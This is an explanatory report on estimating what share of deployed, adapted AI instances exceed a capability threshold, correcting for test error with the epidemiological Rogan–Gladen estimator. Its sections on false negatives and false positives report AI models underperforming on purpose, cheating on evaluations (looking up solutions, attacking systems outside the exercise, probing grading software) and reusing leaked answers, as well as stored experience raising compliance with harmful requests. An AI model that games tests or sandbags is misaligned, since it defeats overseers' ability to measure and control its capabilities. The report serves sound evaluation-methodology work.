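# Correcting the estimated share of AI instances above a capability threshold for test error

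## Estimating what share of adapted AI instances exceed a capability threshold

One AI model can be in use as thousands of copies that now behave differently, because customers have modified some and others have built up their own memories and skills. An evaluator may want to know what share of those copies can do a specific task, such as breaking into a company network unaided. Testing every copy thoroughly would cost too much, so the practical approach is to draw a sample, give each copy in it a cheaper test and count the positives.

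Any practical test makes mistakes, though. It misses some copies that have the capability and flags some that lack it, and when the capability is rare, the proportion testing positive can easily be double the proportion that has it. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect screening test to estimate how many people carry an infection. Their standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, requires knowing how often the test detects a true case and how often it correctly identifies a non-case as negative.

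### How copies of one model come to differ

An *adapted instance* is one deployed copy of a model together with the memory, skills, adapter or fine-tuned weights that make it differ from other copies. Every copy starts from the same weights, the numbers that training sets. Many copies run as agents, which work through a task in steps and call software tools as they go. An agent can keep a memory by writing notes on past tasks and reading them back later. It can also load skills, which are packages of written procedure for particular kinds of work. A provider can train an adapter for one customer, which is a small set of extra weights added to the shared model. Fine-tuning goes further by continuing the training and changing the model's own weights.

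Much adaptation happens without anyone changing the weights. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) examined custom chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store, which differ only in their written instructions, uploaded documents and connections to outside services. An outside reviewer can see none of these. Other instances change without a customer configuring anything. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent "self-evolving" if its own actions and feedback update something it will reuse, whether that is a memory entry, a tool definition, a skill, a workflow or the weights. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the consequences, in which a software service changes the format it accepts. A light user's agent fails once and recovers,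 while a heavy user's agent, which is full of old notes and has a saved report-writing skill that assumes the old format, may go wrong across unrelated work.

Adaptation measurably changes behaviour. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents store experience from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. On BrowserART, a set of harmful web-browsing tasks, the attack success rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude-4.5-Sonnet. It rose for all seven models tested, even though their weights did not change. Longer prompts do not explain the increase, because in a second version of the experiment GPT-4o reached 51% with stored experience but only 38% when the researchers replaced the experience with padding of the same length. Fine-tuning also introduces random variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers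 Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports different harmfulness scores for models trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds.

These findings concern safety behaviour. An attack success rate measures how often an agent complies with harmful requests, so it can rise without any gain in capability if an agent that could already do the tasks stops refusing.

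In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) had agents write short lessons from their own past runs, merged the lessons into guidelines, and gave the guidelines back to the same model. They tested the effect on 168 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday applications such as email and payments. With all its guidelines, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 89.3% of the tasks, up from 79.8%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b completed 51.2%, up from 39.9%. GLM-5 stayed at 87.5%. The two gains amount to 16 and 19 tasks, well above the five or so that the team treats as noise. Results on individual tasks were much less stable than the totals. About 32 of the 168 tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse between identical runs of DeepSeek-V3.2.

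In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) built cybersecurity agents that rewrite their own prompts and skill library after each failed attempt. On average, the share of tasks these agents solved was 13.6 percentage points higher than the share the unchanged agent solved in sixteen tries. The agents adapt to one target at a time, so the gain may not carry over to the next.

Adaptation can also make an agent worse. Chacko and Islam (2026), in *When Skills Don't Help*, cite benchmark results in which skills raise pass rates by 16.2 points on average but lower them on 16 of 84 tasks. In *REM* (2026), the same stored memory raised the scores of the three weaker of five coding models by 1 to about 4 points and lowered the scores of the two stronger ones. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, fell from 47.5% to 39.4% of problems solved. Each model was run only once, so the direction of these changes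 is more reliable than their size. The widest spread appears in *Experience Rot* (2026), whose tasks were designed to depend on something the agent could have learned earlier. Agents without the earlier task succeeded 3–10% of the time, and agents with valid experience succeeded 97–100% of the time. When a tool had changed since the agent used it, success was 46% after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten.

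That last experiment exaggerates the effect of ordinary use, since its design makes experience decisive. Still, it shows how much two copies of one model can differ because of their histories alone. None of these studies measured the spread across a real population of deployed instances, but they do show that testing the model on release day is not enough to tell how many of its instances are above a given level some months later.

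### The quantity to estimate

AI companies' safety policies use capability thresholds to describe abilities that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of such policies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Counting the instances above a threshold requires turning this description into a cut-off. For example, an instance might count as above the threshold if it solves at least 60% of a named set of network-intrusion tasks without human help and within a fixed budget. The *true share*, π, is the proportion of instances above the threshold in a stated population at a stated date.

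Each of those specifications, including the choice of measure, can change the estimate. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a small Llama model, fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, that scored well below its base model in harmfulness on one benchmark and above it on another. The example again concerns safety, but results for a capability threshold can vary in the same way if the threshold doesn't specify its tasks and conditions.

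To estimate the share, an evaluator needs a list of instances to sample from. The list might be every instance that one provider hosts for paying customers, or every fine-tuned version of a model on a public hub, and the two could give very different shares. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) tested a hand-picked set of fine-tuned versions of small open-weight models, chosen for variety and documentation, and acknowledges that the selection is biased toward publicly documented models. Such a sample suits an audit of what can go wrong, but it cannot give the share for the hub as a whole. The evaluator also has to decide whether to weight instances by use. Without weighting, an instance that serves a million people counts the same as one that nobody uses.

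An estimated share applies only to the date it was measured, because instances keep changing. When Zhao and colleagues retested their agents every 20 steps as the agents accumulated experience, attack success rose sharply at first and then stayed high. Chen and colleagues argue on similar grounds that safety evaluations must be repeated rather than done once.

The average score doesn't show what share of instances exceed the threshold. Suppose 1,000 instances each solve 42% of the intrusion tasks and the threshold is 60%. The average is 42%, and no instance is above the threshold. If 960 of them solve 40% and the other 40 solve 90%, the average is still 42%, but 4% of the instances are above the threshold. Benchmarks seldom test for differences of this kind. Qian and colleagues audited 15 public protocols for testing agents and found none that applied the same change to agents with different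 accumulated histories and traced the effects from one component to another. Their criteria were narrow, and several protocols came close to meeting them.

A worst-case finding also doesn't establish the share. METR (2025) reviewed the methods behind OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss-120b, which were meant to help determine whether a malicious actor could fine-tune the model past the company's danger thresholds. A finding that someone could do so would be consistent with one in ten instances being above the threshold, or with none being above it yet.

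### What the test reports

A *capability test* is a test short enough to give to every sampled instance, with a positive or negative result. A *reference assessment* is a much more thorough examination of an instance, perhaps involving several days of expert effort to draw out its best performance, and its result is used as a proxy for the truth. The two will sometimes disagree, for example because of bad luck on the short test or because an instance underperforms on purpose.

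*Sensitivity* (Se) is the probability that an instance above the threshold tests positive. *Specificity* (Sp) is the probability that an instance below the threshold tests negative, so 1 − Sp is the false-positive rate. Both terms come from medicine, where *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the same definitions for samples known with certainty to be diseased or free of disease.

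In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 instances, 40 are above the threshold, and the test has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95.

| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests positive | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Tests negative | 8 | 912 | 920 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The true share is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. The *apparent share*, p, is the proportion of instances that test positive, which here is 80 in 1,000, or 8%. The evaluator sees only the right-hand column, 80 positives and 920 negatives, and would report twice the true share.

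The test is reasonably good by ordinary standards. It catches four out of five capable instances and wrongly flags one in twenty of the rest. But the rest outnumber the capable instances by 24 to 1, so the test flags 48 instances wrongly and only 32 correctly. If none of the 1,000 instances were capable, the test would still be expected to flag 50, and an unwary reader would take the resulting 5% for a finding. When capable instances are common enough, the test underestimates their share instead. If 500 of the 1,000 were above the threshold, it would flag 400 of them and 25 of the others, giving an apparent share of 42.5% instead of the true 50%.

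Only 32 of the 80 positives in the table, or 40%, are really above the threshold, so a flagged instance is more likely to be below it. An evaluator could learn the true share quite accurately and still be unable to identify the 40 instances that make it up. A decision about one customer's copy requires a reference assessment of that copy.

### A method from epidemiology

Epidemiologists call the true share *true prevalence* and the apparent share *apparent prevalence*. They encountered the difference early because they have long faced the same kind of problem. A health authority wants to know how common an infection is in a population, but the definitive diagnosis is slow or expensive, so it uses a cheaper test. Most of the people tested are healthy, which is when false positives distort the estimate most.

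Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, describe a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate study compared a rapid test commonly used in the region with a laboratory assay and found a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969. Correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, it is very imprecise (the specificity was based on only 32 uninfected people). Correction can also raise an estimate. For a parasitic tapeworm in Poland, *A framework for the design, implementation, and evaluation of output-based surveillance systems* gives an apparent prevalence of 16.5% and a true prevalence of about 18.6%.

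Although the method is available, most epidemiological reports give only the apparent figure, according to the same framework. Edwards and colleagues write that studies in their field overwhelmingly ignore measurement error.

AI researchers have already used the correction to estimate shares of things other than adapted instances. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it to estimate the share of a language model's answers that are correct when another language model grades them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it to estimate the share of pairs of peer reviews that are similar, with GPT-5.4 classifying the pairs at a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968.

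Surveys closer to this subject either do not correct for test error or measure something else. Rodriguez and colleagues tested 782 custom GPTs and found that 58.7% gave at least one response that broke OpenAI's usage policies. This is a share of instances, but it measures compliance rather than capability. It is also an apparent share, because an automated judge identified the violations. The judge agreed closely with human annotators, with an F1 score of 0.975 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms). *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) counts skills rather than instances, and its detector flagged 26.1% of skills for security vulnerabilities. About 87% of the flagged skills were real cases, and the detector caught about 83% of all real cases, which together imply a true share near 27%. The apparent share is close to the true one because missed cases and false alarms nearly cancel,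 which would not happen if the same detector were used for a rarer property.

As of December 2026, no AI developer, government institute or research group appears to have published an error-corrected share of adapted instances above a capability threshold. The correction method is established, but it comes from another field. The HIV survey could take its error rates from an existing study, by other researchers, of a commonly used test in pregnant women. An evaluator of adapted instances would probably have to run a study to measure their own test's error rates first.

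## How a capability test misclassifies an instance

A capability test misclassifies an instance when its result disagrees with the reference assessment. False negatives lower sensitivity, and false positives lower specificity. A fault in the test changes an instance's classification only if it moves the score across the cut-off. If the cut-off is 60% of tasks solved, a fault that lowers scores by five percentage points makes an instance that should score 63% a false negative, but an instance that should score 90% is still classified correctly.

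An evaluator can measure either error rate directly only by giving both examinations to the same instances. No published study appears to have done this for adapted instances and a capability threshold. The evidence comes mostly from agent benchmarks, which record how often an agent completes tasks under various conditions. Those figures suggest how large the error rates might be, but none of them can be used unadjusted in a correction formula. The closest figure to a true sensitivity comes from a food-ordering service, where researchers measured the share of real faults that an automated checking system caught.

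### Capable instances that test negative

An agent that can solve a task often fails it on the first try. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that automated tests can check. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the problems on an average single run. With five tries per problem, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times. If the threshold concerns what an instance can do given a few tries, a single-try test will classify many instances above the threshold as below it.

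Allowing more attempts lowers specificity, however. Suppose a capable instance passes a test 60% of the time and an instance below the threshold passes it 5% of the time. One attempt gives a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95. If the evaluator allows five independent attempts and counts any pass as a positive, sensitivity rises to 0.99 and specificity falls to 0.77.

Weak tools are another common cause. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of misleading scores found in agents' logs, the step-by-step records of what they did. In some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and adding a missing tool frequently improved performance by over 10%. In *AgentLens*, a benchmark for coding assistants (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), the model Kimi K2.6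 finished last of 17 entries. However, 20 of 21 reviews of its tool use reported badly formatted commands, which the team traced to a fault at the service that relayed requests to the model. Once the commands were in a simple format, the model could usually use the tools.

The test's instructions can also affect whether an instance passes. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents four scientific tasks, most of which required finding and running a specialist program. They varied how much the agent was told, from nothing extra to a full recipe, along with its time limit, its underlying model and two other settings. In the main experiments, information had the largest effect on the score, larger than that of model size. For Claude Sonnet 5, which they tested separately, the time limit mattered more than information. A test with sparse instructions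 therefore partly measures whether an instance can work out what the evaluator wants, and an instance whose customer normally supplies those details may fail it.

Refusals also lower sensitivity. Kirgis and colleagues note that some models decline a task and others stop working partway through, and that benchmarks score both as failures. For this reason, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, switches off developers' cybersecurity filters when it measures what a model can do. Few evaluators have that access. In August 2026, Axios reported that many network defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models (*OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*). An evaluator who tests customers' instances with the filters on would meet them too. Since some fine-tuning weakens refusals, the test could miss a larger share of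 the capable instances in one group than in another.

Outdated notes in an agent's memory can make it fail a test task, as in *Experience Rot*, but whether this is a test error depends on how the evaluator defined the threshold. If the threshold applies to the instance as deployed, with its memory, and the notes interfere whatever the examiner tries, the instance is less capable. The failure is a false negative only if the instance would show the ability in the reference assessment, given more time or a prompt to ignore old notes.

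A test can misclassify an instance because some of its tasks are faulty. Kirgis and colleagues examined the results of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark of 50 simulated customer-service tasks. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks where the more capable agents did worse. Language models then judged whether the benchmark should have accepted the answers, and the researchers checked each flagged task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine contradicted the written policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

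Those two averages imply that, on average, agents solved less than 2% of the faulty tasks on all five attempts. A 60% cut-off by that measure would therefore have been almost impossible to reach on the original benchmark. The test's sensitivity would have been close to zero, and no one could have detected this from the list of positives and negatives.

An instance may also do badly on purpose, which lowers sensitivity in the same way.

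### How much better elicitation raises the result

Elicitation means drawing out the best performance an instance can give. The most systematic recent measurements vary an agent's computation budget, counted in tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested six leading models on five benchmarks with budgets 10 to 1,000 times the published defaults. Scores on some benchmarks, including the mathematics test FrontierMath, kept improving well beyond the usual budgets, while scores on others improved less.

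AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. Models solved about 8% of AISI's short cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. No model completed a simulated network attack, which would take a human expert around 20 hours, until the budget was at least 30 million tokens.

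The effect is larger when AISI expresses it as a time horizon, which here means the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on the short cybersecurity tasks, the estimated horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

The sensitivity lost by testing on a smaller budget depends on how many instances fall below the threshold on that test but above it on the reference assessment. A 25% gain from a larger budget therefore doesn't mean that the small-budget test misses a quarter of capable instances. For example, an instance might have a horizon of 2 hours on the small budget and 14 hours on the large one, which the reference assessment uses. The small-budget test would wrongly classify it as negative if the threshold were 8 hours, but both tests would classify it as positive if the threshold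 were 1 hour. The same applies to scores. If a small budget takes ten points off every instance's score and the cut-off is 60%, the test misses no capable instances when their correct scores are all 90%, and misses all of them when their correct scores are all 65%.

AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones. A sensitivity measured on last year's instances may therefore be too high for this year's, even if the test hasn't changed. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

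Some apparent differences in tools are really differences in speed. A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compared two harnesses on a benchmark of command-line tasks. With the default time limit, OpenAI's models scored much higher in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in a generic one, but most of the gap disappeared when the models had more time. An evaluator who can't reproduce each customer's harness may be able to recover some of the lost sensitivity by extending the time limit.

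More generous test conditions don't always give more accurate results. The protocol in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* allowed unlimited submissions, in some runs with minimal feedback on whether an answer was correct. These conditions may suit a threshold about hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether the attack worked, but they would overstate what an instance can do in a job where nobody tells it whether its first attempt was right. The reference assessment should use the conditions that the threshold's definition allows.

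### Instances below the threshold that test positive

The simplest cause of a false positive is luck. Suppose a test has 20 tasks and a cut-off of 60%. An instance with a 50% chance of solving each task has an expected score below the cut-off, but it will solve 12 or more tasks and test positive about one time in four.

A recorded success can be partly luck. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. Counting the other 12 as passes is an error if the threshold requires an instance to do the task reliably, but not if one success is enough, as it may be for someone breaking into a network.

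Leaked answers are different, because an instance that passes by using them may have no ability at all. Kirgis and colleagues list cybersecurity agents that found the solutions to their exercises on blogs, and web agents that found the benchmark's data online. Blocking internet access would prevent this, but AISI deliberately allows access in some tests because a human attacker would have it. Allowing access protects the test's sensitivity but may reduce its specificity. An adapted instance that keeps notes could also store the answers from one round of testing and reuse them in the next.

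An agent can also take a shortcut that satisfies the grader. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked for cheating sometimes attempted it on cybersecurity tests, for example by looking up solutions, attacking systems outside the exercise or probing the testing software for the answer. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates count attempts, many of which may fail, and include attempts by models that could have solved the task honestly, so they are not false-positive rates. AISI reads the transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, but an evaluator with thousands of instances to test would probably have to rely on an automated monitor, which can miss cases.

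How a test scores cheating can decide which side of a threshold a model falls on. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and estimated the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) when it discarded the runs with cheating. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. With a threshold of 40 hours, the model tests negative under the first rule and positive under the other two. Counting cheating as failure protects specificity, but it lowers sensitivity when a model cheats on a task it could have done properly.

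In related work, Sediqin and colleagues looked for correct answers with no traceable work behind them. On Agents' Last Exam, they found 1 among Claude Opus 5's 22 recorded passes and 10 among GPT-5.6 Sol's 21. They checked all of GPT-5.6 Sol's flagged runs by hand and upheld every flag. But an answer without a trace doesn't prove cheating or incapacity, so these proportions suggest how far specificity might fall but don't measure it.

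Finally, a test's set-up can accidentally help the model. Some coding benchmarks let agents read a project's later history, where they could look up the fix they were supposed to write. Graders also give credit by mistake. When Sediqin and colleagues reran the benchmark's own grading code on the saved work, between 2 and 9 of each model's recorded passes came out as failures, and one or two recorded failures came out as passes. On that benchmark at least, grading errors mostly favoured the models.

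### Errors that change on a rerun and errors that do not

*Random error* changes when the evaluator reruns the test on the same instance in the same state. For example, an instance that passes by luck will probably not do so again. *Persistent error* stays the same across reruns, as when a broken grader rejects the same correct answer every time. Averaging repeated runs therefore reduces only random error. If the instance keeps a memory, the evaluator has to restore a saved copy before each run, because otherwise the second run tests a slightly different instance.

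| Cause | Lowers | On a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Too few attempts | Sensitivity | Often changes |
| Budget far too small | Sensitivity | Persists |
| Missing tools or instructions | Sensitivity | Mostly persists |
| Refusals | Sensitivity | Changes if the instance refuses only sometimes |
| Distracting memory | Sensitivity | Tends to persist until the memory changes |
| Broken task, or grader that rejects successes | Sensitivity | Persists |
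| Lucky run | Specificity | Changes |
| Leaked or remembered answer | Specificity | Persists while the answer is within reach |
| Shortcut that satisfies the grader | Specificity | Changes if the instance takes it only sometimes |
| Set-up error that helps | Specificity | Persists |

Several studies have measured the random part of test error. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 trajectories, each a complete record of one run on one task, from three models, two harnesses and two settings for the randomness of the model's output. For a single configuration, the total score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs. Setting the randomness to zero didn't remove the variation, partly because the software that serves the model isn't perfectly repeatable. Runs of the same agent usually diverged within the first few per cent of the text and then followed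 different strategies.

With a spread of a few points, a 500-task test will misclassify only instances close to the cut-off. An affordable test would be much shorter. If results on different tasks vary independently, a 50-task test has about three times the spread of a 500-task test, so many more instances are close enough to the cut-off to be misclassified.

Podivilov and colleagues found that results on individual tasks can vary between runs even when the overall score is stable. They ran one configuration of the model GLM-5.1 five times on 16 coding scenarios, each with two kinds of simulated user, for a total of 32 combinations. It passed 15 combinations every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. The overall quality score varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100. A capability test built from a handful of such scenarios could give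 the same instance different results on different runs.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, put this on a common scale with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, a measure that psychologists and medical researchers use for the reliability of a measurement:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between tasks, which differ in difficulty, and σ_w² is the variance within a task, because the same agent can succeed on one trial and fail on the next. An ICC of 1 means that repeated trials always agree. The team ran most of its agents 64 times on each question. The ICC ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, whose questions require reasoning and tool use, and from 0.4955 to 0.7118 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents. GPT-4o had the lowest ICC on GAIA's hardest questions, where it answered 6.6%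 correctly and about 70% of the variance was between trials of the same question. GPT-5 answered 44.2% of those questions correctly, with an ICC of 0.629.

An ICC compares questions for one agent and is neither a sensitivity nor a specificity. An evaluator of adapted instances needs to know how well a test separates one instance from another. An ICC also can't detect persistent error, because a high value shows that a result is repeatable, not that it is correct. If a grader rejects the right answer to a question on all 64 trials, the question merely looks hard, and the ICC goes up.

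Wiedmann and colleagues come closer to the comparison an evaluator needs because they varied the agent. They ran 432 configurations five times on each of their four tasks. On the three tasks where the specialist program was better than the agent's own model, about 54% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration and 46% from differences between configurations. These figures exclude runs that never made a serious attempt, and including them makes the noise larger. The researchers designed the grid of configurations, so the proportion could be quite different among real customers' instances.

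There is less evidence on persistent error, because repeating a test doesn't reveal it and someone has to check the results against a better source. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compares what an automated quality check flagged with what human reviewers found by reading the test conversations in full. The agent being tested takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch the automated check caught 2 of 9 recurring faults, or 22%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations it caught none of 23 confirmed defects. The pooled estimate is about 18%.

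These figures are sensitivities in form, but they measure how well a check detects faults in conversations, not how well a test detects instances above a threshold. They also rest on small numbers, and the researchers didn't measure specificity. If a similar check graded a capability test, its low sensitivity to faults would lower the test's specificity rather than its sensitivity, because the check would pass work it should reject.

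A language model judged each conversation, and in a set of 220 it noted a suspected bug in 125. Of those notes, 114 described problems with confirming the order or keeping track of the cart. The scoring form had no category for such problems, and the judge filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The scores didn't affect the pass-or-fail decision, which depended only on whether the agent had crashed, failed to respond or broken a fixed rule. All 220 conversations therefore passed, and rerunning the check would have passed them all again, repeating the misses.

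## Correcting the share that tests positive

An evaluator who knows a test's sensitivity and specificity can calculate the apparent share that any true share would produce. The evaluator can then reverse the calculation to estimate the true share from an observed apparent share. If the capability is rare or the test is weak, the estimate can be useless or even negative.

### From the true share to the apparent share and back

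Some positives are correct and some are false. Instances above the threshold make up a share π of the population, and each tests positive with probability Se. The rest make up 1 − π, and each tests positive with probability 1 − Sp. The apparent share is the sum:

p = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

In the running example, that is 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.08. Collecting the terms that contain π gives a second form, which appears in *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024):

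p = (1 − Sp) + J·π

This is a straight line. It starts at the false-positive rate, when no instance is above the threshold, and rises with slope J, which is Se + Sp − 1. Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the running example, (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 4%, which is the true share.

The same steps work in counts. Among 1,000 instances, a false-positive rate of 5% would produce about 50 positives even if none were capable. The sample had 80, which leaves 30 to explain. Replacing one incapable instance with a capable one adds 0.75 to the expected number of positives, because the capable one tests positive 80% of the time and the incapable one would have done so 5% of the time anyway. So 30 extra positives imply 30 / 0.75 = 40 capable instances. (The sample really contained 48 false positives, not 50, because only 960 of its instances were incapable.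 Dividing by 0.75 instead of 0.80 allows for that.)

Rogan and Gladen published the estimator in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (*American Journal of Epidemiology*, 1978). They showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence and gave the adjustment. According to Edwards and colleagues, they also held that a procedure counts as a test only if it detects disease better than chance, meaning that a true case is more likely to test positive than a non-case is (Se > 1 − Sp, or J > 0). The paper also gives variance formulas, from which a user can calculate a margin of error.

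The estimator needs information from outside the survey, because one equation cannot be solved for three unknowns (the true share, the sensitivity and the specificity), as Speybroeck, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2012) point out in *Misclassification errors in prevalence estimation*. An apparent share of 8% implies a true share of 8% if the test is perfect, 4% if it is the test in the running example, and 10% if it has the same sensitivity as that test but never gives a false positive. If the specificity is 0.92, the same apparent share implies that no instance is above the threshold. Speybroeck and colleagues add that a test's error rates under field conditions may differ from the manufacturer's figures.

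In the HIV survey that Edwards and colleagues describe, 12 of 225 participants (5.3%) tested positive. In the validation study, the rapid test was positive for 208 of 221 infected people (94.1%) and negative for 31 of 32 uninfected people (96.9%). The corrected share is (0.053 + 0.969 − 1) / (0.941 + 0.969 − 1) = 2.4%. On these figures, about seven of the 12 positives were probably false.

That conclusion depends heavily on one person, the only uninfected participant in the validation study who tested positive. The corrected share would be 5.7% if that person had tested negative, and −1.0% if one more uninfected participant had tested positive.

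Another 19 people in the survey declined the rapid test, and on average they were younger and more educated than those who took it. Edwards and colleagues gave extra weight to tested participants who resembled those who declined. This raised the apparent share to 5.4% and the corrected share to 2.5%. An evaluator whose customers sometimes refuse testing could likewise adjust the apparent share for refusals and then correct it for test error. Adjusting in this order is valid if the test's error rates do not depend on the characteristics used to set the weights.

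### When the raw share is too high and when it is too low

The gap between the apparent and the true share is

p − π = (1 − Sp) − (2 − Se − Sp)·π

The amount by which the raw share overstates the true share π shrinks as π grows, and reaches zero at π = (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp). For the test in the running example, this is 0.05 / 0.25 = 20%. Above 20%, the raw share understates the true share.

| True share | Apparent share | Positives that are really above the threshold |
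|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | None |
| 1% | 5.75% | 14% |
| 4% | 8% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 60% | 50% | 96% |
| 100% | 80% | All |

At the crossing point the test still makes mistakes, but the number of false positives equals the number of missed cases. Speybroeck and colleagues show the two effects separately for an infection that 20% of people have. If the test had a sensitivity of 80% and no false positives, 16% of people would test positive. With perfect sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, 28% would test positive, and with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, 24% would.

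Because false positives and false negatives partly cancel, reducing only one of them can make the raw share less accurate. Suppose the evaluator in the running example improves the test until it catches every capable instance but leaves its false-positive rate at 5%. The raw share rises from 8% to 8.8%, further from the true 4%. Lowering the false-positive rate to 1% and leaving sensitivity at 0.80 would instead bring the raw share down to about 4.2%.

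Test error also makes changes look smaller than they are. If the true share doubles from 4% to 8%, the apparent share rises only from 8% to 11%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives the general rule for comparing two language models with the same automated judge, and the rule applies equally to two surveys of instances. The difference between the apparent shares is J times the true difference, so an evaluator can recover the true change by dividing the apparent change by J, here 3 points / 0.75 = 4 points. The false-positive rate cancels out of the comparison only if the error rates were the same in both surveys, which is a large assumption for instances that keep learning.

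### Rare capabilities

The raw share is least useful when few instances are above the threshold, which we hope is the case for any capability dangerous enough to have one. In the running example, the raw share is 5% on average if no instance is above the threshold and 5.75% if one in a hundred is. A modest sample is too small to distinguish these two cases by the raw share.

The size of the problem relative to the true share has a simple formula. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use it at Pinterest, the image-sharing site, where they estimate what share of users' views go to content that breaks the rules. A language model labels a sample of content every day. If f is its false-positive rate and r its recall (another name for sensitivity), the relative error of the raw share is

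(p − π) / π = f/π − (1 − r + f)

Suppose 0.1% of views go to violating content, and the labeller has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 90%. Out of a million views, 1,000 are violations. The labeller correctly flags 900 of them and wrongly flags 999 harmless views, for a total of 1,899, so the raw share is about 90% too high. More than half of the flagged views are harmless, even though the labeller wrongly flags only one harmless view in a thousand.

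Because the formula divides f by π, the relative error from false positives grows without limit as the capability gets rarer. The effect of missed cases is bounded, and a drop in recall from 90% to 50% lowers the relative error by 40 percentage points whatever the true share. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune the labeller's instructions to give as few false positives as possible while keeping recall above a minimum. They also treat a sudden rise in the measured share as suspect until they have rerun the labels and experts have checked the most influential positives.

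Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected share. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share, or when the gap between the labeller and human reviewers approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect. This makes sense for a company that follows a daily trend with a closely monitored labeller, because correcting adds the uncertainty of the estimated error rates to every figure. An evaluator who wants to know the level of a rare capability can seldom skip the correction. In the running example, the false-positive rate is 5% and the measured share is 8%, a ratio more than six times Pinterest's limit.

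An evaluator who weights instances by use needs to weight the error rates the same way. If heavily used instances have long, cluttered memories and the test misses more of the capable ones among them, an unweighted sensitivity will be too high for a use-weighted share. In the Pinterest system, Dobi and colleagues avoid this mismatch by choosing validation items with the same sampling method as the survey.

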